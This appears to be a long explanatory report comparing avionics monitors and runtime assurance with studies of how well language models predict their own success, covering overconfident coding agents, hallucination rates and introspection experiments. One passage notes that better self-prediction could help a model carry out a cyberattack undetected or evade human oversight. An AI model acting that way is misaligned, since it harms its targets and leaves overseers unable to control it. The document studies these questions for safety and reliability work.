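In an invented example, a good flight computer causes 100 violations per billion hours, and shared sensors cause one more. A monitor with *P*₁ = 0.001 would miss the one from the sensors and about 0.1 of the others, so undetected violations would fall from 101 to 1.1. Suppose that *P*₂ is also 0.001, that an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm every 1,000 hours, and that shared equipment adds one false alarm per billion hours. Under the formula, there could then be up to 1,001 false alarms per billion hours.

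On these figures, the monitor prevents about 100 undetected violations and may add about 1,000 false alarms. It reduces the total risk only if a false alarm does less than a tenth of the harm of a missed violation. The monitor is clearly worth having if an alarm only lights a lamp and the crew checks the gauges, but it could make the aircraft less safe if an alarm disconnects the last working computer. This calculation assumes that the system successfully handles every true alarm.

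When a false alarm has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *P*₂ might need to be as low as one in a million. The requirement can be less strict if testing the monitor for false alarms gives evidence that *F*B is also low.

### Two monitors that watched the wrong thing

Even a perfect monitor detects only the condition its designers chose. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 registered G-VATL was flying from Hong Kong to London when two engines lost power over Europe. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew diverted to Amsterdam.

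Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft in which two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks. The computers compared their health, and the healthier one drove the outputs to the data bus. Both had known faults, but the aircraft met the minimum requirements for flight. The computer judged healthier calculated the right commands for the pumps, but a fault prevented it from driving the bus, so the pumps never received them.

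A separate unit also measured the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the computer that displayed warnings ignored this unit unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensors and could measure the levels better. This made the independent monitor depend on the health reports of the computers it was supposed to back up, so its warning would not be displayed as long as either computer was reported healthy.

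The investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would also change what the unit measures. A low level in the engine tanks appears late, but a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight. They expect such a check to produce few false alarms, and a false alarm would only lead the crew to run a standard fuel checklist.

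On 12 May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an A300, acted when it should not have. It was designed to detect a faulty data bus by checking for physically implausible data, such as a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The aircraft stalled repeatedly and actually rolled faster than that. The monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

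The monitor had followed its specification, so proving its program correct against that specification would not have prevented the incident. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a simple monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because it could not distinguish a violent manoeuvre from a faulty bus using the available data. They suggest a more fault-tolerant bus, or checksums that would reveal corrupted messages directly.

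### Runtime assurance: handing control to a simpler controller

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design that pairs the complex controller that normally runs a machine with a simpler backup that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A decision module monitors the machine and switches control to the backup before the complex controller can bring the machine to a state from which the backup could not recover. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs of this type. The complex controller may be a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify in advance.

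The decision module checks only whether the backup could still keep the machine safe. It doesn't use the complex controller's report of its own health or compare that controller's answers with any other system's. Engineers use the term "recoverable region" for the set of conditions in which the backup could keep the machine safe. At each check, the complex controller may stay in control only if the machine would remain inside this region until the module can next intervene, whatever command the controller gives.

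Suppose a learned controller is flying an aircraft towards the ground at *v* metres per second. A switch to the backup takes effect *d* seconds after the last safe check, and in that time the learned controller could increase the descent at *w* metres per second squared. The backup can then slow the descent at *a* metres per second squared. To level off before reaching the ground, the aircraft needs a height of

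*vd* + ½*wd*² + (*v* + *wd*)² / 2*a*

The first two terms give the height lost before the backup takes effect, and the last gives the height the backup needs to stop the descent. With a descent of 20 metres per second, a delay of half a second, and 5 for both *w* and *a*, the total is about 61 metres. If the altimeter can be wrong by 5 metres, the module has to switch at 66 metres.

At 40 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 201 metres. An alarm fixed at 66 metres would come far too late at that speed, and one fixed at 201 metres would interrupt many safe descents at the lower speed. The module therefore has to account for speed as well as height, the delay in its own response, and the worst the learned controller could do during that delay.

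The monitor also has to know what the backup can do. If a damaged elevator reduces *a* from 5 to 4, the backup needs about 74 metres, and the aircraft will hit the ground if the switch happens at 66 metres. The problem of reporting health now applies to the backup, the sensors and the elevator instead of the complex controller. These are simpler and easier to test, but the backup may sit unused for months and can develop latent faults. It may also use the same elevator as the complex controller.

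Switching too early can also disrupt the mission. If the aircraft needs to fly at 60 metres, the module may keep taking over from a controller that is working well. A more capable backup or a shorter delay reduces this conflict. The module should return control only once the aircraft is well inside the recoverable region, so that the two controllers don't alternate at its edge.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, covers this approach in its practice F3269, revised in 2021. The practice uses monitors and recovery functions to bound the behaviour of aircraft with functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. The aircraft guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite apply a similar idea to the effort spent on assurance. A function that needs the highest level of assurance, A, can combine a working channel developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

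In one well-known system, the complex controller is a human. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic system that prevents ground collisions. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the last chance to recover is about to pass, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with normal flying above preventing collisions, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking control from them.

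## How accurately do AI systems predict their own success and failure?

In a runtime assurance system, the decision module can ignore the complex controller's self-report because it has its own measurements and a formula for the safe limit. Someone who uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to repair a program or read an X-ray often has nothing comparable. The easiest signal to get is the model's own estimate of its chance of success, which is a health report on one task rather than on the whole system.

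### How researchers ask a model for its confidence

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. Earlier studies often used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. But some companies don't release them, and they partly reflect wording, since a model may divide its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. In many recent studies, researchers instead ask the model to estimate how likely it is to be right.

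In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed each model a Python programming problem and told it not to solve the problem yet. They warned it that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake" and asked it to reply only with the percentage likelihood that it would produce a correct solution in a single attempt. They separately gave the model the same problem to solve and used a set of tests to check whether its code worked. They switched off the private reasoning that some models can do before replying, which would have let them solve the problem first and then rate the result.

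The estimate comes from the same network that writes the program, much as a built-in test runs on the processor it checks. It can still be useful, but we can only tell how useful by comparing many estimates with what happened.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten tasks

Suppose three AI systems each attempt ten tasks, complete four and fail six. Each one reports its chance of success on every task:

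| System | Reports on the four successes | Reports on the six failures | Average report | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40% | 0.5 |
| B | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 84% | 1 |
| C | 90, 90, 80, 70 | 90, 80, 80, 80, 70, 60 | 79% | 0.67 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. A system that reports 40 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 40 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help predict which tasks it will fail.

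Discrimination is how well the reports separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. System B separates them perfectly, although its average report is 44 points too high. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. System C has 24 possible pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher report in 13 pairs and the two are equal in six, so the AUROC is (13 + 3) / 24, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

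To measure calibration, researchers often group reports by similar confidence, find the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. System B's confidence is 10 points too low on the tasks it rates at 90 per cent and 80 points too high on the others, which gives a calibration error of 52 points, or 0.52.

A user who keeps records can correct for poor calibration. After enough tasks, the user can see that a report of 90 from system B means success and 80 means failure. This correction doesn't help with system A. System C's reports for good and bad work overlap, which is the same problem that made thresholds difficult in flight computers. A user who accepts only reports of 90 gets two good results and one bad one, and rejects two good ones. Accepting 80 as well adds one good result and three bad ones.

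### Coding agents before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, language models that work through a task in many steps by reading and editing files and running commands. The agents attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software tasks that require, on average, changing 107 lines across about four files. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

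For each task, one copy of a model did the work, and other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages:

- Before the work, the estimating copy read the task and the existing program.
- During the work, it also saw the steps taken so far, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the total.
- After the work, it read the finished patch (the set of changes to the program) and judged whether it was correct.
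- In a second version of the final review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The average estimates, some of them calculated here from the reported gaps, were:

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
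| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All three models overestimated their success, both before and after doing the tasks. Most errors were false reports of good health. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the success estimates for failed tasks were 70 per cent or higher, while 11 per cent of those for successful tasks were below 30 per cent.

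The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Before the work, the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With a finished patch to read, it fell slightly, to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. These drops are within the margin of error, as are most of the differences between the scores and chance. For Claude's estimates before the work, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

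Surprisingly, seeing the patch didn't help the system predict whether it had succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one task, which was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the system estimated a 45 per cent chance of success before starting and warned that the setting's exact name would be hard to find without an outside reference. After the work, it raised the estimate to 82 per cent because the patch's logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

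The estimates fell towards the actual success rate during the work, and Claude's average passed it somewhere between the halfway and three-quarter points. But Claude's estimates fell on 97 per cent of tasks, and they fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to complete (by 46 points) than on those it failed (by 38). A manager who stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped nearly everything. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

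As probabilities, these estimates were less accurate than quoting each model's average success rate every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. GPT's estimates scored 0.33 before the work, 0.40 after it and 0.31 after a search for bugs. Quoting GPT's average success rate of 35 per cent every time would have scored 0.23 (0.35 × 0.65). The same method would have scored 0.17 for Gemini, whose best score was 0.51, and 0.20 for Claude, whose best was 0.26. The method requires a record of results on similar tasks, and like system A it can't show which patch to check first.

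### Does looking for bugs help?

Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success improved calibration for all three, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. On one task, the ordinary review gave a one-line patch that failed an 85 per cent chance of success. The review that looked for bugs first found that another part of the program would drop the new information, and put the chance at 25 per cent.

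Overall, though, the bug search just lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount whether the patches worked (11 points) or not (12 points). A statistical correction to the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Since GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, the corrected estimates must mostly have been close to 35 per cent, which again resembles system A.

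Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on faulty ones, while Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on faulty patches suggest that the search found real faults, but each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the differences could be due to chance.

Taking the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work gave its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst calibration error, 0.44. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

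The study's estimating copies couldn't run the program or its tests, which a coding agent can often do in practice, so the results show only how well the models judge code by reading it. The study also defines success as passing the benchmark's tests, so if those tests reject a sound patch, a high estimate of success counts as overconfident even though it was right.

### Newer models were not generally better

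Barkan and colleagues had already found overconfidence in a wider range of models. They collected estimates from Meta's Llama models up to Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5 of their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from those they would fail.

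In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were neither less overconfident nor better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. More capable Claude models improved on both, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

A model can become less overconfident by getting better at its tasks, without getting better at judging its own performance. If it always reports 90 per cent confidence, it is 55 points too high when it succeeds on 35 per cent of tasks, but only 5 points too high when it succeeds on 85 per cent. The gap returns if the tasks get harder. This could explain part of the trend in overconfidence across Claude models, but not the rise in AUROC, which doesn't automatically increase with the success rate.

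A second experiment gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 longer software repairs from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. After every command, the model estimated its chance of success. All ten models were overconfident, even though the prompt explained that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not success on the task. The four models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

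In Barkan and colleagues' study, the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became much less confident in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The studies used different models and tasks, but how they asked about confidence may matter just as much. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model how likely it was to finish successfully. Kaddour and colleagues gave the unfinished work to a separate copy of the model and told it to consider, among other things, signs of confusion. If the wording can reverse the trend, a rise or fall in confidence is weak evidence of how well the work is going.

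The Sonnet models first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would not, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they didn't. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) made this distinction significantly better after finishing than after their first command.

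### What overconfidence costs when failure is expensive

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers kept the earlier contracts and their results in the conversation and prompted the model to learn from its failures.

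Half the tasks were ones that all the original models had solved, and the rest were ones that none had. These two kinds should be easier to tell apart than tasks near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came later and received a slightly adjusted set. The 512 series covered every possible order of the two kinds. Accepting every contract, or none, would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

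Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates slightly, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half the offers, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while some models learned little.

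Most of this gain came from accepting fewer contracts, not from better discrimination. Suppose, for example, that a model accepts 99 per cent of the contracts it can complete and 95 per cent of those it can't, and earns about 2 cents per contract. If it demands more confidence before accepting, it might accept 65 per cent of the first kind and 35 per cent of the second. It would then earn 15 cents per contract, although its estimates separate the two kinds no better than before.

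The models' decisions mostly followed their estimates. Each model accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, with a margin of caution. The losses therefore came mainly from errors in the estimates, not from a failure to act on them.

This matters more as failure becomes more expensive. If success earns *G* and failure costs *L*, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is greater than

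*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a model earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, it should accept a task only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If failure costs $9, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. A model that reports a 95 per cent chance would then accept the task, with an expected gain of 50 cents. If its actual chance is 70 per cent, it loses $2 on average.

Better estimates of their own success and failure would make some systems more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model that carries out a cyberattack on someone's behalf and can predict which actions would fail and expose it. The same ability would help a model trying to evade human oversight.

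### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to tell whether its answer is wrong. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, science, translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability on a scale from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness. It rated its confidence last. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, a small version of GPT-5.2 and several smaller open models.

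Ratings of effort and ability often predicted errors better than confidence did, with high effort indicating likely failure. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model had a higher AUROC than confidence, by an average of 0.067 for the proprietary models and 0.089 for the open ones. These figures somewhat overstate what a user would gain by choosing one rating in advance, because they use whichever rating turned out best, and confidence was one of the candidates. Effort was also closer to actual performance on average than confidence was, while the emotional ratings added little.

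Questions about effort worked best for problems that needed several steps of reasoning. Questions about ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts, perhaps because a model can produce a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether such ratings help a model decide when not to answer. They used the harder tasks and told the models to consider confidence, effort, ability or all three before answering or declining. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the questions each model chose to answer:

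| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Small GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 28.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 26.6 |
| Could decline | 32.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 52.5 | 27.4 |
| Considered confidence | 35.2 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 27.8 |
| Considered effort | 39.4 | 46.9 | 45.7 | 53.0 | 27.0 |
| Considered all three | 41.5 | 53.4 | 45.8 | 53.2 | 29.3 |

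Claude's and DeepSeek's accuracy improved substantially, but even in its best result DeepSeek was wrong on nearly half of the questions it answered. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. Its ratings helped predict which of its answers would be wrong, but it rarely declined to answer those questions. A health report in an aircraft has the same weakness if the selection logic doesn't act on it.

### Handing an X-ray to a radiologist

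The radiology test RadLE 2.0 counts the decision not to answer toward the score. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" was an acceptable reply.

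A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points. A model that answers five cases with high confidence and gets three right scores 10 points (30 − 20). It would have scored 30 if it had answered "I don't know" on the two it got wrong.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models were almost as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the gap in scores came from confident errors. According to the research team, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. Open models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

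Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, Claude Fable 5 scored highest when confidence was included, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing over uncertain cases. The handover measure also depends on how many cases a model handles alone and how reliable it is on those, so a model can't score best by declining everything.

The scoring rule is lenient by medical standards. A fully confident answer gains points on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If a confident misdiagnosis does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, that threshold should be 90 per cent, and the models' scores would probably fall further. The CRASH Lab has announced a full scientific paper, which should make the results easier to check.

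### Which findings may have dated?

Most of the detailed figures above describe models from 2024 and 2025. By late November 2026, the leading models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The success rates in Kaddour and colleagues' study are the most likely to be out of date, and the exact size of the overconfidence depends on them. Barkan and colleagues' first experiment and their contract experiment also ran without private reasoning, which many current models use.

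Newer models aren't always better at declining questions they can't answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This share is called the "hallucination rate". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the leading overall score in June 2026 but a hallucination rate of 55 per cent. A month later, Claude Opus 5 scored better overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 percentage points higher, at 50 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the increase to the model answering more often when it is uncertain.

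*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes quick, informal experiments in which recent models instead underestimated their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Access to the web and the ability to test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. When an estimate did change, it was mostly because the model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it must be a newer model.

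Variengien suggests that models' descriptions of themselves may come largely from what their training text says about older models. If so, each new generation would tend to underestimate its own abilities. This would be a false fault report about the whole system, and a user who relied on it might unnecessarily give the work to a person or a weaker model.

This is consistent with the studies of overconfidence, because a model can guess a low score for itself on an index and still report a 90 per cent chance of success on a repair it is about to get wrong. Testing the newest models on Barkan and colleagues' contracts, or Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, would show whether the models' estimates for individual tasks have also become too low.

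## What does an AI system's report about itself measure, and can training improve it?

A coding model that reports an 85 per cent chance of success could have arrived at that figure in several ways. Research on language models suggests three possible sources:

- Access to its internal state. Something that happens inside the model as it works, such as whether it retrieved a stored fact, could influence the report. An outside observer wouldn't have this information.
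- Agreement among its possible answers. A model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. If almost all the probability falls on one answer, the model will repeat that answer nearly every time, and it may report high confidence for that reason.
- General beliefs about what such models can do. Training text or feedback on past results may indicate that language models are good at translation and poor at counting words. Variengien's explanation for models that underestimate themselves, that they rely on descriptions of older models, belongs here.

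The sources overlap, since agreement among a model's answers is also a fact about its internal state, but they miss different errors. General beliefs can't show that a particular attempt is going badly, and answers can agree because the model makes the same mistake every time. Internal access could reveal either kind of error, but only if the error leaves a trace inside the model.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

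*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined which of these sources a model learns to use. The study tested ten small open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without working through the problem first.

For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option, which they call its accuracy. They then added a small component that reads the model's internal activity, and trained both to predict this accuracy from the question alone. The training changed the model so much that it could no longer answer questions, so the trained copy was predicting the accuracy of the original. The final tests used topics that they had left out of training entirely, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

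Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from reading the models' internal activity instead of asking for a written percentage.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

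consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. *H* is the sum of each option's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability, even if that option is wrong. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely.

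### A wrong answer that the model gives every time

Four invented questions show how accuracy and consistency can differ:

| Question | Probability of options A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | A | 97% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | B | 1% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | A | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | A | 25% | 0 |

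A report based on consistency would warn the user about questions 3 and 4, but it would rate questions 1 and 2 equally highly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with probability as concentrated as in the first two rows, and gets 90 right. A user with good records of the model's accuracy could correct every report to 90 per cent. The corrected reports would be perfectly calibrated, but they would not help the user find the ten errors. For the same reason, repeating a calculation does not reveal an error if the processor core gives the same wrong product every time.

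The trained models did make this mistake. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical questions and then tested on medical topics outside its training. Its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

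On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to the training material. The held-back topic was easy multiplication, and the model had trained on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency again. The same was true of individual questions, where confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

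The models also learned to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results. Of the three sources, it fits under general beliefs about what the model can do, though it is more detailed.

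Consistency carries over to new topics because a model can assess it for any question. But the model has no direct access to the truth, and it may have learned a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model.

A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful, and it should rise as models become more capable, because a more capable model's consistent answers are more often right. The experiment also covered only small models recalling facts. A larger model that works through a problem may notice a contradiction it would miss if it answered directly.

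### How to separate introspection from inference

An accurate self-report doesn't prove that a model has access to its internal state, because the model may have inferred the answer from its own output. One test concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. Some models can write a sentence and then tell whether their temperature was high or low, which looks like introspection but may be an inference from the sentence.

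*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model's self-report depends on internal access. One model writes a sentence and reports its own sampling temperature. A different model then sees the same prompt and sentence and judges the first model's temperature. If the second model is just as accurate, the self-report is no evidence of internal access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's finding that the models' reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature. A model told to write something eccentric at a low temperature could therefore report a high one.

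A second control changes the model's internal state and leaves the visible text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this approach at Anthropic:

1. He recorded a model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. The difference served as a numerical pattern for "all caps".
2. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity, and asked whether it noticed one.
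3. On some trials he added the pattern to the model's activity, and on others he added nothing.

In Lindsey's example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it reported nothing unusual. The model reported the injection at the start of its reply, before the injected pattern had influenced any text from which the model could have inferred it. This is evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, but Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, even when the pattern was injected at the best strength and place in the network. Lindsey also stresses that other details in the replies may have been invented.

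*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, so their reports resembled a general fault light without a fault code. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an internal check can also give a wrong result. He inserted an out-of-place "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later described the word as an accident. When he also injected a pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before the word, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state, which he had altered. In the same way, a fault that corrupts both a model's answer and the internal record behind it could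 make the model report that it is healthy when it isn't.

### Does a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

Noticing an injected pattern is very different from noticing a wrong answer. A more direct test of health reports compares a model's predictions of its own success with another model's predictions for the same questions.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a model had no advantage over another model in predicting whether its own answers would be correct. They trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6 per cent of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2 per cent of the time. When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both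 models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answers about 78 per cent of such questions correctly and a predictor that always expected success would have scored about the same. But Xiao and colleagues found similar results with other models and methods. They also trained one small model on the past results of eight models, and it predicted those models' successes better than separate predictors trained on one model each. This suggests that much of the useful information comes from a record of results.

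*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why such comparisons may hide a real advantage. In its tests, pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 per cent of factual questions. Perfect predictions of one model's success would therefore be right about the other model about 80 per cent of the time, without any information about that other model's internal state.

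Simple classifiers were trained to predict whether each model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's. On all questions together, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. Predictions were less accurate on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly than on the full set. On these questions, using a model's own activity improved the AUROC by about 5 per cent for factual questions but gave no advantage in mathematics.

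This result is evidence for limited internal access, but it concerns information that researchers could extract from the model. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes a percentage.

Other studies are also divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, however, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own ways of behaving, but the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

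### Rewarding confidence that matches the outcome

Whatever a self-report measures at first, developers can train it against what actually happened. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text game about household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the final result of an attempt, *Y*, was 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each stated confidence *c* in that attempt then earned the reward

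1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This rule rewards accurate probabilities. If the real chance of success is 30 per cent, a report of 30 per cent scores 0.79 on average, while 90 per cent scores 0.43 and zero scores 0.70. The agent also received a reward for completing the task, and some versions of the training adjusted the formula slightly.

The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, as average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. The untrained agent completed about 20 per cent of its attempts, but failed attempts ran about four times as long, so only 5.7 per cent of all steps belonged to successful ones. Reporting 5.7 per cent at every step would have given almost no calibration error.

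Discrimination improved too, though by less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format produced no clear gain. The agent's reports improved while the share of tasks it completed stayed about the same.

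Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. The agent became better at recognising, even at its first step, which tasks it would fail, but not measurably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A dispatcher could use such reports to decide which jobs to give the agent, but they would be much less useful for deciding when to interrupt it.

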